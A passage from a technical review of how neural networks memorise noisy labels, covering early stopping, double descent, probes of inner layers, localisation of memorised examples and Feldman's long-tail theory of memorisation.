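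After five steps the output is about 0.6 on all 100 photographs, so the method classifies even the mislabelled ones as cats. The output on a mislabelled photograph takes about 4,700 steps to turn negative and match its label. The average is a strong direction of the data, and the exceptions lie along weak ones. Real networks can change their similarities during training, but *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that deep linear networks, whose training is not linear, also learn the strongest directions first.

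In the same example, a new cat photograph with a similarity of 0.99 to all 100 photographs gets an output of about 0.6 however long training lasts, because the exceptions cancel out. But if its similarity to one mislabelled photograph is 0.995, the fully trained method misclassifies it. The mislabelled photograph has a coefficient of about −160 (−1.6/0.01), so the extra similarity of 0.005 lowers the output by 0.8, to −0.2. After five steps, the same extra similarity would have changed the output by less than 0.001. The harm from long training therefore depends on how many new images are unusually close to a mislabelled one.

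### A guarantee for stopping early

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) formalises this picture in a theorem about two-layer networks. The theorem assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true class, although a class may contain several clusters. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ. At most a fraction ρ of the training labels in each cluster are wrong.

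If ρ is at most δ/8, the clusters are tight enough and the network is wide enough, then with high probability the network at some point in training gives the right answer for every input near a cluster centre, including the training examples with wrong labels. The required width depends on the clusters, not on the number of examples. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. For ten evenly spaced classes, δ is only 2/9, so the limit is below 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that a network with a separate output for each class might tolerate more.

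They also prove that the network's weights must move far from their starting values to fit the wrong labels. Two inputs in the same cluster are at most a small distance ε apart, and if one has a wrong label, the network must turn that small difference into an output difference of at least δ. This requires the weights to move by at least about δ/ε. Fitting the true labels requires a much shorter move, whose length does not grow with the size of the training set. If all the inputs in a cluster are identical, the network cannot fit the wrong labels at all, so early stopping is unnecessary.

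A four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters was trained on 50,000 MNIST images, some with corrupted labels. After 200 passes through the data, it had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and its test accuracy had dropped. When training was stopped after a few passes, test accuracy stayed high, and the network gave almost every training image its true label even when half of the labels were corrupted.

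The theorem guarantees a good network early in training, but it does not prove that the network gets worse later. Li and colleagues argue only that moving the weights further from their starting point probably reduces generalisation. The theorem also assumes that the data form clusters, which is a strong assumption for photographs, although Li and colleagues found a few strong directions and many weak ones in networks on CIFAR-10.

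### Good early, tempered late

Mallinar and colleagues compared early stopping with training until the network had fitted every label. They trained Wide ResNets to tell zeros from ones in photographs of street numbers, with up to half of the labels flipped. For each noise level and training set size, they used cross-validation to choose when to stop early, which means training on one part of the data and checking on the rest. With early stopping, the noise profile approached zero as they added data, even at sizeable noise levels, so the outcome was nearly benign. When the same kind of network fitted every label, the profile settled on a roughly straight line well above zero, which is tempered overfitting.

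They saw the same contrast in perceptrons that sorted MNIST digits into even and odd. Test error approached zero as the training set grew when training stopped after one pass through the data, but not when it continued to interpolation. Choosing when to stop does not require clean labels, because random flips at a rate below 50% do not change how classifiers rank by accuracy, given enough held-out examples.

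A simpler task showed when the damage starts. Mallinar and colleagues trained a perceptron on points from a sphere. The true output was 1 for every point, and the training outputs had added noise with a variance of 1, so the lowest possible squared error on new noisy outputs was 1. Training and test error fell together until they were close to 1. Training error then fell below 1, which required fitting the noise, and from that point test error rose for the rest of training.

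Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculate how this timing depends on the size of the network. In their main example, the output to be predicted depends on a single direction of the input, plus noise. The network has m hidden units, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. If the output weights start small, training has three stages:

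1. **Learning the feature.** In a time that does not depend on m, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. **A long plateau.** Until the training time is comparable to m, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant.
3. **Overfitting.** Training error then falls to zero and test error rises.

The separation arises because the total size of the output weights must grow from a constant to about √m before the network can fit the noise. This growth takes a long time in a wide network. In the last stage the network loses the direction it had found, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". Its final test error matches that of a kernel method whose measure of similarity does not adapt to the data.

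In this theory, a larger network overfits later. A network ten times as wide can train for about ten times as long, in the theory's units of time, before it overfits, so choosing when to stop requires less precision. But it still deteriorates if training continues. The calculation comes from statistical physics and describes a simplified network in which random functions replace the real prediction errors. Montanari and Urbani also prove two results that support it, and the equations matched the behaviour of real two-layer networks well.

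### The worst size is the one that barely fits

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the training set. With wrong labels in that set, test error first fell as the networks got wider, then rose, then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak was close to the width at which a network could just fit all its training labels. The second fall runs against classical statistics, which suggests that once a model is large enough to overfit, making it larger does more harm.

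The original CIFAR-10 labels produced a plateau, which grew into a peak as the team added label noise. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise. Noise also moved the peak towards wider networks, because fitting wrong labels takes more capacity. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms both effects but notes that not every combination of model and task has a peak.

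Linear regression shows why noisy labels do so much harm when a model is only just large enough to fit them. Suppose there are n examples, p equally strong features, and label noise of variance σ². Leaving aside the error in learning the true function, the squared error on new noisy labels is σ² × n/(n − p) when p is well below n. When p is well above n, the formula for kernel regression from the previous section gives σ² × p/(p − n).

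| Features per example (p/n) | Fits every label? | Squared error, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 2 |
| 0.9 | No | 10 |
| 1.1 | Yes | 11 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 10 | Yes | 1.1 |

Near p = n, essentially one solution fits the labels, and it needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. With many more features, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise thinly across the features. Everything in the last column is multiplied by σ², so more noise means a higher peak. Nakkiran and colleagues think something similar happens in deep networks, and point out that a mismatch between the model and the true function can act like noise. In support, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the peak. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about the same work, gives the example of a polynomial of degree 1,000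 that passes through every training point yet stays close to the true curve.

Training time has a similar effect to size. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This number grows with the width of the network and with the length of training, and they expect trouble when it is close to the number of training examples. With 20% wrong labels, their ResNets behaved in three ways:

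- **Small networks** never came close to fitting the noise, so test error kept falling throughout training.
- **Medium networks** only just fitted their labels by the end. Test error fell and then rose, so it was better to stop early.
- **Large networks** passed through the critical point during training. Test error fell, rose and fell again.

In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final test error was lower than its first minimum. Adding data can also push a network towards the critical point. For some translation models, enlarging the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made the predictions worse.

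Early stopping can help networks that are not near the critical size, although Nakkiran and colleagues infer that it helps only those that are. It removed most of the harm in Wide ResNets trained on street numbers, which had ample capacity. Test error can also fall a second time and still end far above the best possible level. Extra size moves a network away from the peak, but the evidence that it removes the remaining harm is mixed. Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST needed more hidden units to do their best when some examples were noise, perhaps because extra capacity lets a network store noise without disturbing what it has learned. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relation between capacity and accuracy on held-out images. Width also made almost no difference in Kornowski and colleagues' experiments.

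Double descent may matter less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it is not expected to appear when training is stopped early, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Wilson adds that physicists described it in simple models three decades ago, so it is not unique to deep learning.

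### Networks that did best at the end

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give the strongest evidence against early stopping in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars, each with a fixed label of "cat" or "dog" chosen at random. During training they tracked the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of training cars on which the network disagreed with the random label. When that share reaches zero, the network has memorised the labels of all the cars.

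The experiments compared convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, two residual networks, and a model with fixed random features and a trained last layer. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. Training used squared error and lasted 1,500 passes through the data, without augmentation or weight decay.

In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as they memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised every car, and then it hardly rose. These networks classified every car according to its label, but they had not interpolated the training set exactly, because their squared error on it was still positive and falling.

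The result held under many changes to the training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification), augmented images and a falling learning rate, on networks with about 2.7 million parameters. Test error reached a plateau and stayed there for up to 2,000 passes. For one residual network, they also varied the number of training images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of cars from 0 to 80%. These changes moved the plateau considerably, but test error still did not rise much once the network had memorised the cars.

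An analysis of kernel regression examined whether interpolation can be the best stopping point. It used a synthetic task, the rules-and-facts model, in which a share ε of the labels is random and the others follow a linear rule. The kernel's similarity score has a linear part, with strength μ₁, and a nonlinear remainder, with strength μ⋆. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, so different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the nonlinear part mainly raises each example's similarity to itself. The nonlinear part can therefore store a random label with almost no effect on other predictions. It also limits the linear part, much as a penalty on large weights would.

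Training to the end gives the lowest test error for a given kernel exactly when

**μ₁/μ⋆ ≤ 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).**

The limit is about 0.83 when 20% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. There are three cases:

- **Above the limit,** the linear part is too strong and bends to fit the noise. Test error falls and then rises, so stopping early helps.
- **Below the limit,** test error falls until the model has fitted every label. But the linear part is too weak, so the final error is higher than a better-balanced kernel could reach.
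- **Exactly at the limit,** the model that fits every label has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The last case is a stronger result than benign overfitting, which involves no comparison between the fully trained model and earlier stopping points. Even above the limit, stopping early may help little. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped the benefit for one kernel over a range of noise levels and training set sizes, and the map's contours run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

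Kernels trained on real photographs behaved similarly. With cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars, test error rose late in training for some Gaussian kernels and barely rose for others. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how a deep network would come to have the right balance between the two parts.

### Do the findings conflict?

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments put the noise in different places. The main experiment put it on cars but tested the network only on cats and dogs, so it could not detect mistakes on new cars. Nakkiran and Bansal's network, trained with some cats mislabelled, repeated the errors almost only on new cats. If the network in the main experiment behaved the same way, it would give random answers on new cars while its test error on cats and dogs stayed flat. The main experiment therefore shows that a deep network can confine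 the damage to the kind of image that carries the noise. Shallow networks did this less well, perhaps because they separate cars from animals less clearly.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová removed this difference in a control experiment by replacing the cars with 1,400 randomly labelled cats and dogs. About half of the random labels were right by chance, so about 10% of all the training labels were wrong. With squared error, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes again had their lowest average test error after memorising every random label, although in some of them the error then rose visibly. With cross-entropy and augmentation, all five architectures stayed close to their best test error.

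A flat test error curve is evidence that long training can be safe, but the wrong labels may still have done harm. The curve compares a network with its own earlier state, not with a network trained on correct labels. Late in training, a network fits both difficult correct labels and wrong ones, and the benefit of fitting the correct labels can offset the harm of fitting the wrong ones.

The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.1, to illustrate how the same effect of noise could produce both results. Suppose there are two classes and a network trained on clean labels has a test error of e. If noise makes the network repeat a share p of wrong labels, its test error becomes e + (1 − 2e) × p.

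| Task | Test error before fitting the noise | Final test error with clean labels | Final test error with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with few examples | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| Easy, with many examples | 2% | 1% | 10.8% |

Stopping early gains almost nine percentage points on the easy task but only one on the hard task, a gain that would be difficult to see on a plot. Telling cats from dogs with a few thousand small photographs is hard and telling zeros from ones is easy, so the difference in difficulty could account for much of the disagreement. Nobody has measured how far the two effects offset each other in these networks.

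Training set size may matter too. The largest training set in the controls had 9,216 images, less than a fifth of CIFAR-10, while tempered overfitting describes the error that remains as the data grow without limit. The kernel theory also lets the number of dimensions grow with the data, the setting in which a model can most easily fit noise without harm. Neither the experiments nor the theory rules out that stopping early helps more with a much larger training set.

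The choice of loss explains only part of the difference. Montanari and Urbani's theory and the perceptron trained on the sphere both track squared error, which can rise while every predicted class stays the same. If an output should be 1 and falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the squared error rises but the sign is still right. The street-number experiment counted misclassified images, however, so its predictions did get worse. The control with cats and dogs switched from squared error to cross-entropy, but it also added augmentation and used a different learning-rate schedule, and any of these three changes could have made the late rise smaller.

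Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesise that, in image classification, large, deep networks with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. The street-number results count against this broad claim, as does the sharp fall in accuracy that Wen and colleagues saw late in training when they flipped CIFAR-10 labels. The control with cats and dogs is compatible with a narrower claim, that early stopping helps little when few labels are wrong and the network still has much to learn from the correct ones.

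## What does a network that has memorised wrong labels still know about the true ones?

Test error measures only a network's final answers. When test error rises as a network fits wrong labels, training may have destroyed the internal features that separate the true classes, or those features may remain in the inner layers while the output no longer reflects them. In the second case, it might be possible to repair the network without retraining it.

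Researchers can tell these cases apart with a probe, a simple classifier that takes one inner layer's output as its input. If a probe classifies new images better than the network does, that layer holds information about the true classes that the network's answers do not reflect.

### Reading the inner layers

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained perceptrons and convolutional networks on image sets with labels replaced uniformly at random, until most of the networks fitted nearly all the labels. They built a probe for each layer. For each class, the probe takes the layer's outputs for all training images carrying that label, right or wrong, and finds the directions that account for 99% of their variation. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions span the subspace at the smallest angle to the layer's output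 for that image.

The probe uses the same noisy labels as the network. In 31 of 32 combinations of network, dataset and corruption rate, the probe at its best layer was more accurate than the network on correctly labelled test images. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for two of the networks. The last column is for a second probe, built from the true training labels.

| Network and data | Corruption rate | Network's own output | Probe from noisy labels | Probe from true labels |
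|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 20% | 87 | 97 | 97 |
| | 40% | 73 | 96 | 97 |
| | 60% | 54 | 95 | 96 |
| | 80% | 32 | 83 | 96 |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 67 | 67 | 69 |
| | 40% | 52 | 62 | 68 |
| | 60% | 34 | 58 | 67 |
| | 80% | 20 | 44 | 66 |

The gains were smaller on harder tasks. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 at a corruption rate of 80%, the probe raised accuracy only from 3.4% to 5.0%.

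When all the labels were random, the probe built from those labels no longer beat the network, because they contained no information about the true classes. The probe built from true labels still reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, although the networks' own predictions were no better than chance.

### Does the probe find knowledge or supply it?

The last column of the table is weak evidence about what the networks learned. A probe built from tens of thousands of correct labels is itself a trained classifier, and it needs only features that keep the classes apart.

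Even the probe built from noisy labels can remove much of the noise by averaging. At a corruption rate of 80% with ten equally common classes, 28% of the images labelled "3" are threes, and each other digit makes up 8%. If a layer's features depend only on the image, the average features of the ten labelled groups differ in the same directions as those of the ten true classes, but only a fifth as much. With thousands of images per group, these smaller differences are enough to tell the classes apart. A probe that compares each new image with these averages did about as well overall as the one in the table.

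Ketha and Ramaswamy checked for this by applying their probe to untrained networks with random weights. At corruption rates above 20%, the probe on these untrained networks also generally beat the trained networks' own output. Comparing the probe's results on trained and untrained networks is therefore a fairer test of what training contributes. The trained network usually gave the better result in at least one layer, but not always. For the MNIST perceptron at 80% corruption, the untrained network did better, so the 83% in the table is not evidence that training preserved anything.

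The ResNet figures need similar caution. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that the probe did best on that network's earliest layers. Probe accuracy on the very first of these stayed roughly flat throughout training. At high corruption rates, the probe was more accurate on some early layers before training than the network itself ever was.

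The follow-up also contains better evidence that training preserves some information about the true labels. It introduces a linear probe that uses one direction per class, the strongest direction in the features of the images with that label. The probe assigns each image to the class whose direction best matches the image's features. It did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in every case but one, an AlexNet trained on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) at a corruption rate of 80%.

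A network's output layer also scores each class by a weighted sum of features, so Ketha and Ramaswamy could replace its weights with the probe's directions and set its constants to zero. In most of the networks, this raised test accuracy without further training or corrected labels. In several networks they checked, accuracy on the noisy training labels fell to about the share of those labels that were correct, which suggests that the edited networks no longer gave the memorised answers. The true classes must still have lain along strong directions of the last hidden layer, while the original output weights also used weaker directions that stored the wrong labels.

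A standard linear probe, trained to fit the noisy labels, did worse in many layers, and in most networks its accuracy in some layers fell along with the network's. So how a probe uses the labels matters as much as whether it is linear. The edit did not help the ResNet, especially at lower corruption rates. The gains usually faded when training resumed on the same noisy labels, though these tests used only one run each.

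Early in training, the network's accuracy and the probe's mostly rose together. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell further than the probe's. For the MNIST perceptron, the probe recovered most of the accuracy that early stopping would have kept. The probe did better than early stopping for the AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 at corruption rates below 60%.

A probe can recover the true class from the features of new images even when it fails to do so for the training images. For the MNIST perceptron at 80%, the probe assigned the true label to 83% of new digits but only 8% of the mislabelled training digits.

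### Damage near the output

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared layers without using labels. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in layer A and ranks it among all the other images by distance from that image in layer B. The average rank, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of images, is close to 0 if A predicts the distances in B and close to 1 if the two are unrelated. With 2,000 images, an average rank of 20 gives 0.02. The result can change when A and B are swapped, and the layer that predicts the other better is the more informative one.

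They trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. In very wide networks, the last hidden layer was almost the same whether the labels were clean or moderately noisy, since each version could be used to predict the other. This layer also predicted the network's ten output scores well when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy, even in the widest networks. The noise therefore mostly changed the last step, from hidden layer to output.

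Umar and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that very wide hidden layers come to resemble random features. Such features can support a good classifier without being learned from labels, so label noise does little damage to these layers. The similarity does not mean that the hidden layers learned the true classes despite the noise.

When Umar and colleagues trained wide enough perceptrons on MNIST with fully random labels, the resulting features were less informative than untrained random features, and a classifier trained on them with true labels did worse than one trained on the random features. Ketha and Ramaswamy generally found at least one layer in which training on corrupted labels had improved on random weights, but their networks had several layers to choose from, while Umar and colleagues' perceptrons had only one.

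### A rule hidden under the wrong answers

With photographs, it is hard to say exactly what a correct internal rule would look like. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by using modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of all the pairs (a, b) for P = 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong.

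For networks that square their hidden units' inputs, there is a known exact solution built from waves. Take P = 5 and the sum 3 + 4, whose answer is 2. Each hidden unit stores three lists of five weights, one each for the first number, the second number and the possible answers. In the solution, each list is a cosine wave. The unit adds the entries for 3 and 4, squares the result and multiplies it by the wave over answers. Because 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), the square contains a wave in a + b. If the shift of each answer wave equals the sum of the shifts of its two input waves, then adding up many units with different shifts cancels everything except a score proportional to

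**cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)**

for each possible answer c. For 3 + 4, the scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2.

Now suppose that the training label for 3 + 4 is wrongly 4, and that a unit stores part of this exception by raising a single entry in its list over answers. When this bump is written as a sum of waves, it spreads evenly over all the frequencies, so each frequency contains 2/P of it, which is 40% for P = 5 but less than 2% for P = 113. Liu and Lu therefore found the strongest frequency in each unit's answer list and kept only that frequency in all three lists.

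Their main networks used ReLUs, for which nobody knows an exact solution, but the strongest waves closely matched the exact solution for squaring. Even with 80% wrong labels, the filtered networks reached near-perfect test accuracy, while the discarded parts still mostly fit the wrong labels. The researchers supplied the important fact that addition on a circle has periodic structure, but the filter does not set the shifts of the waves. In a network with random weights, these shifts would be unrelated and the useful score would cancel out too, so training must have made them match.

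A theory that predicts only output error can't predict what filtering or editing will achieve, because that also depends on how a model stores its exceptions. For example, the shortest program that fits flipped labels has the same test error as the one-neighbour rule. Removing the part of the program that stores the exceptions would bring its test error to zero, but the one-neighbour rule has no such part to remove.

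These networks also fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training, the reverse of the usual order. Liu and Lu calculate that when each training step uses the whole dataset, as it did here, each wrongly labelled example can receive a stronger push than each correctly labelled one. They report the same effect on MNIST, where after one pass a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels but only 2.86% of the correct ones. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the other nine classes would match a random wrong label 10.8% of the time without having memorised any. After the second pass, the MNIST network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones.

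### Can memorised labels be located and removed?

Several earlier studies placed memorisation in a network's last few layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks trained with 10% wrong labels. They reset one layer of a nine-layer ResNet to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, leaving the other layers unchanged. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the layer had not been trained on those images since the reset. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels. This may explain why editing the output layer did not help Ketha and Ramaswamy's ResNet.

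Maini and colleagues could often change a memorised answer by removing about five neurons or channels, scattered over several layers. Changing the answer for a correctly labelled example took considerably more. They then designed a form of dropout that reserves a few neurons for each training example and switches them on only when that example appears. Removing the reserved neurons after training cut the fit to wrong labels on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled training images. Training can therefore be arranged to keep exceptions separate, but this result doesn't show that ordinary networks do so. In the arithmetic networks, Liu and Lu found that removing whole neurons helped much less than filtering frequencies, because the same neurons served both the rule and the exceptions.

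Findings for language models are similarly mixed. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reviews studies that place memorised text or facts in lower, middle or upper layers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines language models that had memorised false sums such as 42 + 58 = 137 yet still added new numbers correctly. Interventions inside the models showed that the wrong answers were spread over several input tokens and intermediate results, not stored as a table of questions and answers.

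Directions in the space of weights may be a better unit than neurons. Changing the weights in a direction that affects a shared pattern alters the outputs on thousands of images, so it has a much larger average effect than a change that affects only one exception. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, measured these average effects in a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, and kept only the strongest directions. In some layers, this weakened the memorised labels and recovered true ones at well above the chance rate. When they treated all layers together, the method worked only if they averaged over correctly labelled images, which someone with a noisy dataset would not be able to pick out.

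*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) suggests that a network's gradients can show what it still knows about the true labels. As the network memorises wrong labels, the last-layer gradients of individual examples spread over more directions, then over fewer once it has fitted those labels. In a human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, 94% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread at its peak were mislabelled.

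Most of this evidence comes from small image networks, and Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained a larger network, an image transformer with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet and gave 10% of the images random labels. Its test error rose from 22.8% to 31.3%, close to the 30.5% expected of a network that repeats the noise. In its last layer, the strongest tenth of directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorised ones.

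Removing weak directions from a language model with 7 billion parameters greatly reduced its word-for-word recitation of training text, including passages the researchers had not targeted. Logical reasoning largely survived, but arithmetic and factual recall got worse. Some of the model's useful abilities depended on the same kind of narrow, rarely used directions as the memorised text.

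## When does memorising single examples help?

A wrong label and a correct but unusual one look the same to a learner because it cannot predict either from the other examples. It can fit them only by memorising, and if it can't distinguish them, it has to fit both or ignore both. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that ignoring both often reduces accuracy more than fitting both.

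### The long-tail argument

A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, which differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. As a result, many kinds appear exactly once in the training set. Feldman assumes that a learner cannot label a kind reliably until it has seen an example of it.

Whether a single example is worth fitting depends on how often its kind will appear again. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two classes, and knowing one kind's label doesn't help predict another's. Half of all examples come from 500 uncommon kinds, and the other half from 500,000 very rare ones.

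| | Uncommon kinds | Very rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of new examples from each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Test error avoided by fitting those single examples | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

The 184 uncommon kinds make up 18.4% of new examples. A learner that ignores their labels has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which adds the 9.2 points of error. Fitting the 500 very rare examples barely reduces test error, so a learner could skip them if it could tell the two groups apart. But each of the 684 kinds appears once, and nothing in the data separates the groups, so the learner does best by fitting all of them. Its test error is then about 34%, because it still has to guess on kinds that weren't in the training data. If it ignores all the single examples, its error is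 about 43%.

Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. With n training examples and correct labels, expected test error is at least

**lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong),**

where τ is the expected share of new examples that belong to the same kind as an example seen once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind,

**τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].**

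In the example above, τ is 0.00027. A learner that guesses gets 342 of the 684 single examples wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 gives the same 9.2 points. For a more realistic long tail, Feldman assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these single examples loses about 7 points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

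The argument holds only if some kinds of example have a frequency of around 1/n. If all the single examples came from the very rare kinds in the table, ignoring them would raise the test error by only 0.025 points. A generalisation bound that doesn't depend on the frequencies has to hold even when all the single examples are useless outliers, so a learner that used it to decide how many labels to fit would fit none of them.

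### What this implies for wrong labels

If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the label on a single example is still right with probability 0.8, so fitting it remains the best choice. The learner's error on the kinds seen once is then 20%, compared with 50% from guessing, and fitting them reduces overall error by 5.5 points instead of the 9.2 without label noise. To get this reduction, the learner also has to memorise about 137 wrong labels. Feldman's version of the theorem for noisy labels multiplies the added error from not fitting by the learner's margin of confidence in the observed label, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

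Kinds with many examples are different. If nine pictures of a kind have one label and a tenth has another, the nine are enough to predict the right answer, and memorising the tenth label can only do harm. Most of the experiments in this report corrupt labels uniformly, so most of their wrong labels fall on typical images from these well-represented kinds. The long-tail argument gives no reason to fit those labels, so it doesn't contradict the measured rise in test error.

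Feldman's theory may explain why standard methods fit wrong labels anyway. Ordinary benchmarks have few wrong labels, and Feldman assumes that these are mostly on unusual images. When researchers tune their methods for accuracy on such data, the resulting methods memorise readily, and they do badly when a fifth of the labels are corrupted. This explanation is plausible but hard to test directly, because nobody chose the settings with memorisation in mind.

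The argument also requires that memorising one example's label changes the predictions for others of its kind, because two photographs are almost never identical. Feldman calls this coupling, and proves it for nearest-neighbour rules with well-separated kinds and for some linear classifiers in high dimensions. The weighted neighbour vote of Belkin and colleagues limits each label's influence to a tiny region. This makes wrong labels harmless, but it also means that a rare correct label would do almost no good. So a method can't be fully protected from single wrong labels and still learn from single correct ones, unless it has some other way to tell them apart.

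### Measuring memorisation

Feldman also gave memorisation an exact definition. For a training method and one training example, the memorisation score is

**P(the model gives the example its training label) − P(it would do so if trained without that example).**

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. The score is close to 0 for an example the network would have got right anyway, and close to 1 for an example it fits only because that example was in the training set. Averaged over examples and training sets, the score equals the generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference caused by leaving out one example. This equality gives the rough estimate earlier in this report that the small Inception network had to memorise about 14% of CIFAR-10's true labels.

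Computing the scores by leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and 1,200 are not. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second predict the image's label, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

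Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed those images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. Removing memorised images also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on CIFAR-100. The difference on ImageNet is under one point, but if memorised images were mostly unhelpful, we would expect removing them to lower accuracy less than removing random ones.

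More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorised images should each help with particular test images of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training image |
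|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then retrained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which are at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So memorising these training images helped almost only with the similar test images paired with them, as the theory predicts.

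When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 is known to contain many of these. Such pairs result from how the dataset was collected, so they don't show that learning a rare kind of image is useful. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs.

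Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, which failed. They took the features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only a final linear layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features of memorised images were already close to those of other images in their class, so most of the memorising had happened before the last layer.

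### Objections and extensions

Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation could make a network fit random labels less well with little effect on its accuracy on real data, which suggests that memorisation is unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%. By the definition above, these networks memorised a good deal. Only two of the techniques brought training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those two, networks that fitted random labels less well also had lower test accuracy. The reply seems right, but it rests on two techniques in one set of experiments.

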